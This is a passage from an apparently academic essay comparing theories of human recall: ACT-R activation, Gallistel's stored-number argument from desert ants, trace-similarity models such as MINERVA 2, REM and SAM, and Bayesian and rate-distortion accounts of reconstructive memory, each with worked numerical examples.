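Suppose a hotel receptionist hears that Ms Hall is in room 12, and someone asks her for the number 100 seconds later. Let τ be −1.5 and s be 0.4, and ignore everything except base-level activation. With one exposure,

B = ln(100^−0.5) = ln(0.1) ≈ −2.30, so P ≈ 0.12.

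If she also heard the number again 25 seconds before the question,

B = ln(0.1 + 0.2) ≈ −1.20, so P ≈ 0.68.

The second exposure raises her chance of recall from about 12 per cent to 68 per cent. ACT-R also makes retrieval time proportional to e^−A, so she would find the answer three times as fast. If the question came another 100 seconds later, with no further reminder, her chance would drop to about 30 per cent, though the record would still contain the number 12. In this model, forgetting makes a record harder to reach, which fits the student who suddenly recalled Olympia.

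Anderson and Lael Schooler gave a reason for this equation in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991). They examined newspaper headlines, parents' speech to children and the senders of Anderson's email. In all three, the chance that a word or name would turn up again fell with the time since its last appearance and rose with its past frequency, much as recall does. A memory that follows the equation therefore makes the facts a person is most likely to need the easiest to recall. This argument supports the equation for activation, but it would apply equally to a memory without separate records. A good fit to a single forgetting curve is not strong evidence for ACT-R either, because modellers can adjust τ and s to suit an experiment. The model is more convincing when the same settings account for several tasks.

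ACT-R can also retrieve the wrong record. With partial matching switched on, a chunk that differs from the request can still be retrieved, but each mismatch lowers its activation, and small differences lower it less. Suppose the receptionist heard Ms Hall's room number once, 100 seconds ago, but heard that Ms Hill is in room 15 twice, 100 and 25 seconds ago. If someone asks for Ms Hall and the mismatch between the names lowers activation by 0.5, Ms Hill's record has an activation of about −1.70, still higher than the correct record's −2.30. Taken alone, the wrong record has a 38 per cent chance of passing the threshold and the right one only 12 per cent. When both compete, the program will usually return room 15.

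Modellers have used this mechanism to explain children's mistakes in addition. A child asked for 3 + 4, for example, can retrieve the answer to a neighbouring sum. In the hotel example, both records are accurate, but the receptionist gives a wrong answer because the record about someone else was easier to find.

### The numbers an ant has to keep

ACT-R contains records because its designers put them there. Given Piccinini's distinction between modelling and explanation, its success with human data does not show that brains contain records too. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues on separate grounds that brains must contain them, and his clearest example is an insect.

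Desert ants search for food on salt pans in Tunisia, sometimes wandering more than 1,200 metres in over an hour, and then head straight back to the nest. Gallistel (2021) explains in *The physical basis of memory* that an ant does this by dead reckoning. It gets its direction from the sun and its distance from the number of steps it has taken, and it adds each small displacement to a running total. The total needs only two numbers, the distance north or south and the distance east or west. When the ant finds food, it stores the total as the food's location and reverses it to find the way home. Bees can similarly fly to places that another bee has indicated by dancing, in some cases days after the dance.

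No sense organ detects the distance to the nest. The ant has to calculate it, and each calculation needs the result of the previous one. Gallistel concludes that the nervous system must be able to write a quantity to memory, keep it there without loss, and read it in later calculations. He extends the argument to people with the example of a parent whose spouse asks whether there is time to stop at the dry cleaner's before collecting the children. To answer, the parent uses remembered distances, traffic, the usual wait and the nursery's closing time. The parent learned these at different times and could not have known that the same calculation would need them all.

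Gallistel thinks associations cannot serve as stored records. Someone who has linked two names in memory cannot tell from the link alone whether the two people were once married or own a car wash together, but could tell from a record of the marriage. He therefore proposes that the basic elements of memory are numbers, which brains may store in molecules such as RNA inside neurons. Each building block of RNA carries two bits, and a string of 21 bits can represent about two million different values. Adding a building block takes far less energy than sending a nerve impulse.

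Gallistel assumes the ant takes a million paces in an hour, which leaves less than four milliseconds for each, but he estimates that a cell would need about a fifth of a second to build a 21-bit string. The ant therefore could not write a new string at every pace. It would have to alter an existing one or update its total less often, and Gallistel does not say how. This is an objection to only one proposed mechanism, since the ant still has to keep track of its position somehow.

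The behaviour is also consistent with other kinds of storage. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Most Neuroscientists Are Wrong About the Brain* (2015), Gallistel describes asking about 20 leading neuroscientists how a change in synapses, the connections between neurons, could store a number. Several became angry or changed the subject. In principle, a synapse's strength could represent a number, and a pattern of strengths across many synapses could represent a list of numbers. The key-value memories that Gershman and colleagues describe can store such lists. A group of neurons could also keep a temporary total through continuing activity. It is less clear whether real synapses can store numbers quickly and precisely enough, and for long enough.

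### Inside the cell or between cells

Gallistel's favourite physical evidence comes from Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that help to time learned movements. In 2014, Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues at Lund University reported experiments on these cells in ferrets. They stimulated one input to a cell and then, after a fixed delay, another. After many pairings, the first stimulus alone made the cell stop firing, and the timing of this pause matched the delay.

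In the usual theory, changes in synapses select from inputs that already mark the passage of time. The Lund researchers stimulated the incoming fibres directly, so that the signal had no timing pattern, and used a drug to block nearby neurons that might have supplied one. The pause kept its timing. Gallistel takes this as strong evidence that the cell stored the interval internally and that the signal at the synapse only caused the cell to read it out.

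The experiment is good evidence that the timing arises within the cell, but much weaker evidence for a stored number of the kind Gallistel describes. A slow chemical reaction could set the length of the pause without making the interval available to the rest of the brain, just as the amount of sand in an egg timer sets its three minutes but can't be used in a calculation elsewhere. Gallistel's argument from navigation requires a value that many different calculations can use, and the Lund experiments tested only one response.

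Most neuroscientists still think memory is stored mainly in synapses. *Where memory resides*, by Colaço and Najenson, describes extensive support for this view from behavioural tasks, many species and studies of neural circuits, as well as the findings that have encouraged its critics. Synapses change constantly, yet some memories last a lifetime. Moths can avoid a smell that they learned to avoid as caterpillars, although metamorphosis radically reorganises their nervous system. Hibernating rodents retain learned responses after many of the small spines on which synapses form have shrunk back. In a 2018 experiment, researchers injected RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones, which then behaved like the trained animals.

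None of these findings proves that recall works by reading stored records. Some of a caterpillar's connections may survive metamorphosis, and a pattern spread over many synapses can outlast the loss of some of them. The sea slugs had learned from electric shocks to react more strongly to touch, and a molecule that made neurons more excitable could transfer that reaction without carrying a record of any event. Colaço and Najenson note that research on memory transfer remains controversial for empirical and conceptual reasons.

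Synapses pass signals quickly but are unstable, while DNA can preserve information for centuries but changes too slowly to keep up with behaviour. Some researchers therefore suggest that memory uses both mechanisms, with molecules storing memories and synapses helping to retrieve them. Colaço and Najenson point out that both camps would then have to give up part of what they set out to explain, since each has offered its mechanism as an account of storage.

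For theories of recall, the form of a memory trace matters more than its location. Synapses and molecules could each hold either a definite record or a change that is nothing like one. Experiments that bring back a learned fear in rodents by reactivating selected neurons help to locate a trace, but they do not show what form it takes. Gallistel's strongest evidence is still behavioural and concerns quantities such as distance and duration. An ant's ability to store its position exactly makes it more plausible that nervous systems can keep records, but it does not show that the woman in the restaurant stored the memory of her dinner that way.

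### How exact storage can lead to error

An animal can store a quantity correctly and still make an error when it uses it. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf, whose work on step counting Gallistel cites, let ants walk to food and then glued stilts to their legs. On the way home, the ants walked about 50% farther than they should have. Their stored distance was correct for their normal legs, but each step on stilts covered more ground.

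People can make mistakes in more ways, and several of these leave the stored records intact. If the woman added the bread at the table, her memory preserved that mistake accurately. In Underwood's explanation of the DRM illusion, the student also has an accurate record of having thought of the lure.

She may also have retrieved the wrong record. If she has eaten at many similar restaurants, her friend's question could bring back a memory of bread from another evening, just as the receptionist gave Ms Hill's room instead of Ms Hall's. Or she may have found no record of bread and filled it in from her schema, much as Atkinson and Shiffrin expected people to guess the missing part of a trace. Loftus and Palmer's participants may have come to report broken glass in the same way.

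This flexibility is also a weakness. If mistakes can arise at encoding, during the search or afterwards, almost any error is compatible with accurate storage. A model is testable only if it specifies in advance which records a person forms, which of them will compete and when the person will resort to inference. ACT-R can do this for confusions between similar records. It predicts that if the receptionist gives the wrong room number, it will belong to another guest and will usually be one she has heard often or recently.

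Some errors look like compromises rather than confusions between records. A witness who saw a burglar 5 feet 8 inches tall may later estimate his height as 5 feet 9, between his real height and that of a typical man. If no record contains that figure, a program that retrieves one record at a time needs a further step to calculate it, whereas a model that compares the cue with all traces at once can produce it during retrieval.

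## The case for recall as similarity search over imperfect traces

Most psychologists who model memory experiments assume that a cue activates every trace at once, each according to how closely it resembles the cue. The search uses no address and doesn't have to select a single record. This makes the compromise over the burglar's height easy to explain. The question activates the witness's trace of the burglar and, more weakly, her traces of many other men, and 5 feet 9 is a blend of them.

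Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, traces the idea that recall is a similarity search over imperfect traces to a theory Richard Semon published in 1909. Hintzman's version, a simulation called MINERVA 2, is simple enough to calculate by hand.

### Four dinners that make a fifth

MINERVA 2 represents an experience as a row of features, each 1 if present, −1 if absent and 0 if unknown. Every experience leaves its own trace, even if it repeats an earlier one. To compare a cue with a trace, the model multiplies them feature by feature, adds the products and divides by the number of features that are nonzero in at least one of them. It then cubes the result to get the trace's activation.

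Cubing the similarities keeps weak resemblances from outweighing strong ones. It takes 64 traces with a similarity of 0.2 to count for as much as one with a similarity of 0.8, whereas without cubing it would take only four.

Retrieval returns an echo, which has an intensity and a content. The intensity is the sum of all the activations, and Hintzman treats it as a signal of familiarity. The content is the sum of all the traces, each weighted by its activation, which is its cubed similarity to the probe. Gershman and colleagues use the same kind of weighted sum for key-value memory.

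Suppose the woman in the restaurant has had four earlier dinners out, and a dinner has only four features: bread, a tablecloth, candles and flowers. Each dinner lacked one of them, so her traces are (1,1,1,−1), (1,1,−1,1), (1,−1,1,1) and (−1,1,1,1). The table shows the content that each of three cues retrieves, rescaled so that its largest value is 1.

| Cue | Similarity to each trace | Intensity | Content |
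|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,−1), a dinner she had | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | (1,1,1,−1) |
| (1,1,1,1), a dinner she never had | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | (1,1,1,1) |
| (1,−1,−1,1), an unrelated dinner | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | (1,−1,−1,1) |

In the second row, each similarity of 0.5 becomes an activation of 0.125, and the four add up to 0.5. On every feature, three traces contribute 0.125 and one contributes −0.125, for a total of 0.25. So the complete dinner seems half as familiar as a real one, even though she has no trace of it.

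The content column is weaker evidence of recall than it looks, because the unrelated dinner also comes back unchanged. A complete cue already contains the answer, so the two dinners differ only in intensity. Recall needs a cue that leaves the answer out. If every trace has a fifth feature, set to 1 for "in a restaurant", the cue can be that feature alone, (0,0,0,0,1). Its similarity to each trace is 0.2, each activation is 0.008, and the rescaled echo is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1). The woman recalls a dinner with bread, a tablecloth, candles and flowers, although no such dinner took place.

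Each of her traces is separate, complete and accurate, and the false dinner appears only when recall adds them together. So a false memory can occur even if no trace has decayed or been overwritten by later information. The cue may just have been too general. If it had identified one particular evening, it would have activated that evening's trace much more than the others, and she would have recalled that evening.

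Hintzman concluded that people may not need a separate store of general knowledge. A schema could instead be the combined response, or echo, of many stored episodes to a cue. He tested the idea with three categories of random patterns. The model stored three, six or nine examples of each, but never the prototypes. Every example had a category name and 13 other features, four of which differed from the category's prototype. When Hintzman used a category's name as the cue, the echo correlated with the prototype at 0.62 for three examples, 0.73 for six and 0.79 for nine. In one run with nine examples, the echo had the wrong sign on only one feature, so it was closer to the prototype than any stored example was.

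Hintzman then erased each stored feature with 75 per cent probability. The model became worse at classifying both the examples and the prototypes, but its accuracy fell less for the prototypes. The same happens when people learn to sort dot patterns and are tested again weeks later. An old example depends mainly on one trace, while a prototype gets some support from all of them and so can still be classified after much of each trace is lost. This redundancy could also explain why people go on recalling the lure from a DRM list after they have forgotten many of the words that were on it, although Hintzman's simulations tested classification, not memory for word lists.

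Blending also obscures features that only one trace has. Hintzman compares such a feature to a sour note drowned out by a chorus. Yet people often remember details that clashed with their expectations, which a plain sum of traces does not explain.

An echo is also too blurred to serve as an answer, since people say one word rather than an average of words. Hintzman's remedy was to use the echo as a new cue. After three or four rounds, the model usually settles on a nearly perfect copy of one stored name. Sometimes each round takes it further from the right name, and it settles on a wrong one that is as crisp as the false digits from the Xerox scanners. The same model can therefore blend its traces or complete a single pattern, depending on the cue and the number of rounds.

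### Good judgements from bad traces

The woman's four traces were perfect, which real traces are unlikely to be. REM, the model of word recognition, uses much worse traces. In most of the simulations in *A model for recognition memory* (Shiffrin and Steyvers, 1997), each feature of a word has a 4 per cent chance of entering the trace in each unit of study time. After ten units, a trace holds about a third of the word's features. Each stored feature has a 70 per cent chance of having been copied correctly.

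REM gets good decisions out of such traces by taking account of how rare a feature is. If two strangers are both called Smith, they are probably not related, but a shared rare surname is better evidence. In REM, features take whole-number values, and the value *j* occurs with probability

p = g(1 − g)^(j−1).

When *g* is 0.4, the value 1 turns up 40 per cent of the time and the value 3 only about 14 per cent.

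For each trace, the model computes a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observed matches and mismatches if the test word produced the trace, divided by their probability if some other word did. Each match multiplies the ratio by (c + (1 − c)p)/p, where *c* is the probability of correct copying and *p* is the probability of the matching value occurring by chance. Each mismatch multiplies it by 1 − c, and blank features leave it unchanged. With *c* at 0.7, a match on the value 1 multiplies the ratio by 2.05, a match on 3 by 5.16 and a mismatch by 0.3.

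Shiffrin and Steyvers work through a list of two words with four features each. After study, the traces are (–,1,–,3) and (2,2,1,–), where the dashes are blanks and the first 2 is a copying error. The test word (6,1,1,3) was on the list. It matches the first trace on two features, for a ratio of 2.05 × 5.16 ≈ 10.58. It matches the second on one feature and mismatches on two, for a ratio of about 0.18. The average ratio, 5.38, is above 1, so the model responds "old".

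The word (2,3,4,3) was not on the list. Its ratios are 1.55 and 0.29, which average 0.92, so the model classifies it as "new". The first trace alone would have given the wrong answer. Averaging over all the traces corrects for the chance that one matches by accident, which grows with the length of the list.

The same arithmetic accounts for the finding that when people study some words on a list for longer, their recognition of the other words does not get worse. Several earlier models had predicted that it would, because stronger traces should interfere more. In REM, a fuller trace of a different word contains more features that can mismatch the test word, so it is easier to rule out. Shiffrin and Steyvers chose their settings by trying a few sets of values rather than fitting them to the data, so they demonstrate agreement in pattern, not in exact numbers.

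The weight REM gives to rare features may also help with the problem of the drowned-out note. A skull in an office is rare, so a match on it would be strong evidence that a person had seen that office. But this version of REM only models judgments about words that an experimenter presents, whereas a person recalling the skull has to come up with it themselves.

### Searching without a list of addresses

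In free recall nobody presents the words, so a model has to explain how people get from one to the next. SAM, short for "search of associative memory", is the model that Jeroen Raaijmakers and Richard Shiffrin developed for this purpose around 1980. At first the only cue is the context, meaning the time and setting in which the person studied the list. The search then runs in cycles. In each cycle the model samples one trace and tries to recover a word from it:

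P(sampling word i) = Sᵢ / (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)

P(recovering word i) = 1 − e^(−Sᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the strength of the association between the cue and word *i*. *On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting* describes recovery as reconstructing the word's name from whatever features the trace provides, so recalling even a single word involves some reconstruction.

Sampling depends on relative strength and recovery on absolute strength, so strengthening one memory can make another harder to recall. Suppose three words have strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model samples the second word 30 per cent of the time and recovers it in 26 per cent of those attempts, so a given cycle produces it about 8 per cent of the time. If the person practises the first word until its strength is 1.6, the second word's trace does not change, but the model samples it only 15 per cent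 of the time, and its chance of recall in each cycle falls to about 4 per cent. Because people give up after a limited number of failures, they will recall the second word less often. Psychologists have found that practising some items can make related ones harder to recall, although they disagree about whether this kind of competition is the reason.

Once the model recalls a word, it uses that word as a cue alongside the context. It multiplies each word's strengths of association with the two cues, so it favours words associated with both. Words become associated when the person rehearses them together, usually about four at a time, so people who have just recalled one word tend to recall one of its neighbours on the list next. They move forwards about twice as often as backwards. Versions of SAM reproduce this asymmetry but don't explain it, because modellers set the forward associations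 to be twice as strong as the backward ones.

Retrieved-context models give a reason for it. The best known is the temporal context model, which Marc Howard and Michael Kahana published in 2002. It treats context as a pattern that changes gradually as each item leaves its mark:

new context = ρ × old context + β × what the item brings to mind,

where ρ and β set how much of the old context persists and how much the item adds. At retrieval, the current context is the cue. Recalling a word brings back the context in which the person studied it, that context mixes with the current one, and the mixture is the cue for the next word.

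Suppose the list includes *lamp*, *goat* and *river*, in that order, and the person recalls *goat*. This brings back the context in which *goat* appeared, which resembles the contexts of *lamp* and *river* about equally. It also brings back what *goat* already meant to the person, such as farms or cheese. Those thoughts entered the context only when *goat* appeared, so they are part of the context of *river* but not of *lamp*. The way context changes therefore makes the new cue a better match for *river* than for *lamp*, which produces the forward bias.

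Criss and Howard (2015) review REM as a model of recognition and the temporal context model as a model of recall. They call it unsatisfactory that no unified model covers several memory tasks. I agree, because a person who recalls a dinner and then recognises a picture of it presumably uses the same traces for both.

### One wrong word leads to another

The early simulations with SAM contained only the words on the lists, so they could not recall *sleep* after a list of its associates. A 2005 extension, eSAM, added hundreds of other words and a measure of how closely each pair is related in meaning. It also let the association between a word and its context weaken from one list to the next without disappearing.

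This gives the model two sources of intrusions. A word from an earlier list can be recalled because it keeps some association with the context, and a word from no list can be recalled because it is related to the word just recalled. In an experiment that Howard and Kahana published in 1999, people studied many lists of twelve words. On average, they correctly recalled 5.0 words per list, along with 0.50 words from earlier lists and 0.20 from no list. With one group of settings, eSAM produced 4.7, 0.53 and 0.18. In the best fit, only about 4 per cent of a word's association with the context remained by the next list, so most intrusions from earlier lists came from the list just before, as in the experiment.

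Because each recalled word becomes a cue, one error should also make another more likely. In another experiment, after people recalled a correct word that was new to the current list, their next response was a word from an earlier list 9 per cent of the time. After an intrusion from an earlier list, it was 18 per cent. The figures for eSAM were 5 and 22 per cent. An intruded word is most strongly associated with the words that were around it on its own list, so recalling it makes those words more likely to be recalled too.

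eSAM could not account for recall of DRM lists. In *The fSAM Model of False Recall* (2007), Kimball, Smith and Kahana tested 16 versions of a successor against two experiments. On ordinary DRM lists, people recalled the lure 54 per cent of the time in one experiment and 49 per cent in the other, but produced other unstudied words only 0.32 and 0.55 times per list. When Kimball and colleagues rearranged the same words so that each list had one word from each of 15 DRM lists, recall of the lures fell to 7 per cent and intrusions from earlier lists rose from 0.08 to 0.33 per list.

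The versions of the model differed in whether meaning influenced study, recall, both or neither, and in how they combined the associations of several words. A version without any influence of meaning had a root-mean-square error of 0.26 against the data. A version in which only the last recalled word could bring up related ones, as in eSAM, had an error of 0.18. The best version had an error of 0.06. It let meaning influence both study and recall, and it multiplied the associations of all the words currently in mind.

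A small example shows why multiplication works. Suppose *sleep* has an association of 0.5 with each of *bed*, *tired* and *dream*, while *pillow* has 0.9 with *bed* and 0.1 with the other two. Adding the associations gives *sleep* only a slight advantage, 1.5 to 1.1, but multiplying them gives it an advantage of nearly fourteen to one, 0.125 to 0.009. The lure is recalled because it is associated with every word on the list, and a word that is close to only one of them rarely is.

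Kimball and colleagues then weighted the lures 100 times as heavily as anything else in the fit. One of the simpler versions came within 0.08 of the rate at which people recalled lures, but its count of other unstudied words was off by about 1.4 per list, when people produce only about half a word per list. A model can therefore match the lure rate while producing far too many other false memories. The best version matched recall of correct words, lures and other intrusions in four conditions with the same settings, although ten of its settings were adjustable.

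The model also recalled the lures late, as people do. In the experiments, the lures came at the 66th and 63rd percentiles of a person's answers, compared with the 78th and 59th in the model. Much of the first discrepancy came from SAM's assumption that people always begin with the last words they heard. People often didn't in that experiment, and correcting for this lowered the model's figure from 78 to 65.

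Later context models combine drifting context with associations of meaning. One of them, CMR2, also checks each word before reporting it by comparing the context that the word brings back with the current one. If the two differ too much, it withholds the word. A model that only stores and searches has no way to decide what to leave out. The check also suggests how people come to confuse sources. If a witness reads a false account soon after the event and in the same room, the two contexts may be so alike that a planted detail passes the check.

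### Where the meaning comes from

An obvious complaint about these models is that they contain almost no information about what words mean. MINERVA 2 and REM usually represent words as random numbers, so *bed* is no closer to *sleep* than to *carburettor*. In the main tests of fSAM, the associations came from norms, which record the words people say when they hear other words. Deese had already used such responses to predict which lists lead people to recall words that weren't on them. fSAM adds an explanation of how an association produces one of these intrusions, but the association itself comes from human memory, which the model was meant to explain.

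Guitard, Saint-Aubin and colleagues (2025), in *An embedded computational framework of memory*, make much the same complaint about models of serial recall, in which people repeat a list in order. To address it, they take word meanings from text. They gave MINERVA 2 a vocabulary of 41,005 words, each represented by 300 numbers that a statistical method derives from the documents in which the word occurs. Words that occur in similar documents get similar numbers. The model stores a poor copy of each list word together with its position. At recall, it uses the position as a cue, compares the echo with every word in the vocabulary, and reports the closest one, or nothing if no word is close enough.

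In a demonstration with the lure *bass*, the echo became more similar to *bass* as the number of related words on a six-word list rose from none to three to six. When Guitard and colleagues replaced the vocabulary's meaningful numbers with random ones, the similarity stayed near zero whatever was on the list. The model could still recall the words it had studied, but its vocabulary no longer gave it a basis for mistaking *bass* for one of them.

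They then compared the model with 200 people. Half saw lists of related words, and half saw the same words rearranged into unrelated lists. With related lists, people gave the lure in 1.5 per cent of their answers, or on roughly one list in eleven. The model accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the averages for correct answers, omissions and the various kinds of error.

The model was much worse at reproducing the specific words that people wrongly recalled. For the related lists, it reproduced 11 of the 19 lures that people had recalled, but only one of their 20 most common other intrusions. For the unrelated lists, it reproduced three of the 20 most common intrusions. Some of its other errors were similar in meaning to the human ones. So a model can make about the right number of mistakes of each kind while mostly making different mistakes from people, and researchers could not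 have seen this if the model had represented words as random numbers.

The model makes some of its errors because it clears its memory after every list. People recall words from earlier lists more often than words they have yet to see, and the model cannot reproduce this tendency. SAM's extensions and the context models already have a remedy. The model's vocabulary raises a harder question because it acts as a separate store of acceptable answers. Hintzman considered checking the echo against such a store but rejected the idea because he wanted episodes alone to account for general knowledge. The new model makes better predictions partly because it brings the store back. Its word meanings no longer come from memory experiments, but it doesn't learn them from the experiences it stores either.

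Another recent paper, *A global matching model of choice and response times* by Osth, Zhang and Williams, extends the approach to the speed of people's decisions. It models false recognition in the DRM procedure, covering both whether people accept or reject a word and how long they take.

Critics also object that memory is not mainly for lists of words. There has been some progress here too. Guitard and colleagues describe a version of MINERVA 2 that falsely recognises new sentences whose ideas are similar to those it has studied, and even metaphors that express a familiar theme in new words. This is still far from Bartlett's experiment, in which people retold "The War of the Ghosts". A person retelling the story has to put events in a sensible order, and may turn a seal hunt into a fishing trip. Similarity can explain why fishing comes to mind, but retelling it also requires some knowledge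 of how stories go, which models of narrative recall have to include.

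## The case for recall as inference from a compressed trace

Someone who retells a story combines what they kept of it with what they know about how stories go. Some psychologists think recall works much like statistical inference by Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with background knowledge. In their account, the trace is imperfect evidence about the past, and recalling an event means estimating what probably happened. The estimate tends to err towards what usually happens, but they argue that a system with limited memory has to make such errors to be as accurate as possible on average.

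### Averaging a trace with an expectation

Janellen Huttenlocher and her colleagues put this argument into mathematical form in 1991. *Children use categories to maximize accuracy in estimation* (Duffy, Huttenlocher and Crawford, 2006) describes the basic idea. People learn how the members of a category vary and use this knowledge to adjust their estimates of single members, which makes the estimates more accurate on average.

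*A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory* (Hemmer and Steyvers, 2009) applies the model to the sizes of objects. Suppose a woman sees an apple on a screen and later has to adjust a picture of it to its original size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her prior is that apples have a mean size of μ₀, with variance σ₀². The trace gives her *n* noisy samples of the size she saw, each with variance σₘ², and their average is ȳ.

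By Bayes' rule, the probability of any size μ, given the samples, is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of getting those samples from an apple of that size. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the most probable size is the one that makes this sum smallest:

(μ − μ₀)²/σ₀² + n(μ − ȳ)²/σₘ².

The first term grows as the answer moves away from what she expected, and the second grows as it moves away from the trace. Setting the derivative to zero gives

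recalled size = wμ₀ + (1 − w)ȳ, where w = (1/σ₀²) / [(1/σ₀²) + (n/σₘ²)].

Statisticians call one divided by the variance the precision, so *w* is the prior's share of the total precision. If the prior mean is 0.4 with a precision of 200, and the trace has a value of 0.2 with a precision of 600, then *w* is 200/800, or 0.25. She recalls a size of

0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25.

If she were much more certain about the size of apples, with a prior precision of 2,000, she would recall 0.35. If she kept the original prior but had four samples in memory rather than one, she would recall about 0.22.

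Her answer of 0.25 is biased, but the method that produced it is more accurate on average than the trace alone. The weighted average has a mean squared error of 1/800 (about 0.0013), a quarter less than the raw trace's 1/600 (about 0.0017).

That advantage holds across many apples whose sizes vary as she expects, but not for every apple. With these numbers, averaging improves the estimate for the 87 per cent of apples whose true size is within about 0.11 of the prior mean. For an unusual apple with a true size of 0.2, it doubles the mean squared error.

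### Strawberries, apples and blue shapes

Hemmer and Steyvers tested whether people use more than one prior at a time, such as the rough size of fruit in general and of strawberries in particular. If a large strawberry and a small apple appear at the same size on the screen, knowledge of fruit in general should affect both memories equally. Knowledge of each particular fruit should make people remember the strawberry as smaller than it was and the apple as larger.

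To measure these expectations, they asked 18 students to set pictures of fruit and vegetables to the smallest, average and largest size each might have. Another 25 students then saw objects for two seconds each, at sizes within those ranges. When an object reappeared at a different size, the students said whether they remembered it and adjusted it to the size they had seen. They did the same with abstract blue shapes, which appeared at the same sizes as the vegetables.

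| Objects | Shift towards the middle of the category | Effect of the object's usual size |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 12% | 0.022 |
| Vegetables | 19% | 0.042 |
| Abstract shapes | 42% | 0.001 |

The first column of figures shows how much people compressed size differences within a category. If one vegetable was 0.10 larger than another, people remembered a difference of about 0.08. The last column compares objects shown at the same size on the screen. People remembered a fruit that was very small for its kind as 0.022 larger than one that was very large for its kind. The shapes, which have no usual size, showed no reliable effect of this sort.

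So people did draw on both kinds of knowledge. However, the result for the shapes contradicted the basic model. People don't know in advance how big an invented blue shape should be, so their prior should be vague and have little influence. But the shift towards the middle was more than twice as large for the shapes as for the vegetables.

Hemmer and Steyvers responded by changing the model. The original treated the noise in memory as a fixed quantity that the person knows. In the new version, the person has to estimate the noise, and unfamiliar objects leave noisier traces, so even a vague prior can outweigh the trace. The assumption about unfamiliar objects is plausible, because familiar things are easier to store, but they added it after the original model had failed. They also aimed only for a qualitative fit, so the simulations, with settings they chose by hand, reproduce the direction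 of the effects but do not predict the numbers in the table.

### When guessing is a good policy

A prior improves recall only if it matches the world. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, tested how accurate people's expectations are by asking them to list the objects they would expect in a kitchen, an office, a hotel room, a dining room or a street, without showing them a picture. They then scored the lists as if people were recalling particular photographs. The first object on a list was in the photograph 85 per cent of the time. Even after 16 guesses, more than 55 per cent of the objects were correct.

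Other people saw the photographs for two or ten seconds and recalled what was in them. About 90 per cent of the objects they named were there. They were wrong about 9 per cent of the highly expected objects they named and 18 per cent of the unexpected ones. The low error rate for expected objects seems to conflict with Brewer and Treyens's finding that students wrongly recalled books, but Brewer and Treyens had made sure that the office contained no books, and very few offices have none. One dining room in the photographs happened to have no tablecloth, and the intrusion rate rose to 19 per cent there.

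Steyvers and Hemmer conclude that false-memory experiments give a misleading picture of how expectation affects recall. A DRM list leaves out the lure, a word closely related to those on the list, just as the office left out objects people would expect to find there. Relying on expectation usually works, but these experiments test people on the exceptions.

People also recalled the most typical objects in the photographs and the oddest ones, such as a wooden sailboat in a kitchen, better than those in between. Expectation can explain why they recalled the typical objects, but the odd ones are harder to explain because a weighted average is least accurate for unusual things. Steyvers and Hemmer suggest that people grasp the gist of a scene so quickly that they can spend the remaining time on whatever does not belong.

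### How much to keep

The Bayesian model takes a trace as given and explains how to use it, but it does not explain why the woman in the restaurant remembered the broken glass and forgot the bread. Rate–distortion theory, a branch of information theory from the 1950s, addresses that question and applies to any system that must store less than it receives.

The *rate*, R, is the average amount of information that the system keeps about each experience, measured in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The *distortion*, D, is the average cost of the differences between the original and the reconstruction. For each rate there is a lowest possible distortion, and one can find the best compromise by minimising

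D + βR,

where β is the price of keeping another bit. The higher the price, the more the system should discard.

For a single quantity such as the size of an apple, with a bell-shaped prior and squared error as the measure of distortion, the lowest possible distortion is

D = σ₀² × 2^(−2R).

With a prior precision of 200, σ₀² is 0.005. A person who keeps no information about individual apples can do no better than answer 0.4 every time, which gives a mean squared error of 0.005. One bit per apple reduces this to 0.00125, or 1/800, the same error as the weighted average in the earlier example. The trace in that example carries one bit about the apple's size. No method of storing and recalling one bit per apple has a lower average error, so in this sense a biased memory can be the best one available.

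Real experiences are much more complicated than the size of an apple, and ordinary compression software does not make the mistakes people make. A heavily compressed photograph breaks up into square blocks, but people do not report seeing such blocks in their memories. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, think the difference lies in what the compression is based on. They propose that while image software uses simple regularities, such as the tendency of neighbouring points to have similar colours, people compress experiences using semantic memory. Semantic memory works as a generative model, meaning that it has learned the patterns in the world well enough to produce new examples. In what they call *semantic compression*, the trace records how the model interprets an event, and at recall the model fills in details that are likely under that interpretation.

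Inference from a compressed trace gives a simple explanation of the DRM illusion. A person who hears *bed*, *tired* and *dream* can save a lot of space by storing a topic and little else. That topic makes most of the words on the list likely, along with *sleep*, a lure that wasn't on the list. Nagy and colleagues built neural network versions of the model, including one trained on short passages of Wikipedia. That version produced the lures about as often as the words on the lists, as people do.

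They treated delay as a rise in β, reasoning that old information is needed less often and so should take up less space. As compression increased, the Wikipedia model recalled fewer studied words. Its recall of lures rose at first, then fell to almost nothing once compression had removed even the topic. People's recall of lures also outlasts their recall of studied words, and in a two-month experiment the lures eventually faded too.

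The same principle explains why expertise helps memory only in some cases. Chess grandmasters who see a position from a real game for a few seconds can put back nearly every piece, while amateurs manage about five. If the pieces are shuffled first, most of the grandmasters' advantage disappears. A model trained on more games also became better at reconstructing real positions, but improved much less on shuffled ones. Knowledge of chess allows a shorter description of a position only if it is the kind that real games tend to produce.

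A third test used drawings. In 1932 Leonard Carmichael and his colleagues showed people ambiguous figures. One was two circles joined by a line, which they described to some people as eyeglasses and to others as a dumbbell. When people later drew the figure from memory, they made it look more like the object they had been told it was. A model trained on sketches of both objects distorted the figure in the same directions, and more often under stronger compression. People's drawings likewise become more distorted with delay.

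### The trouble with surprises

Semantic compression has trouble explaining gradual forgetting. Nagy and colleagues trained a separate model for each level of compression and gave each one the original material. A person who has forgotten half of an event cannot go back to the original before forgetting the rest, and producing a heavily compressed trace may require information that a lightly compressed one has already lost.

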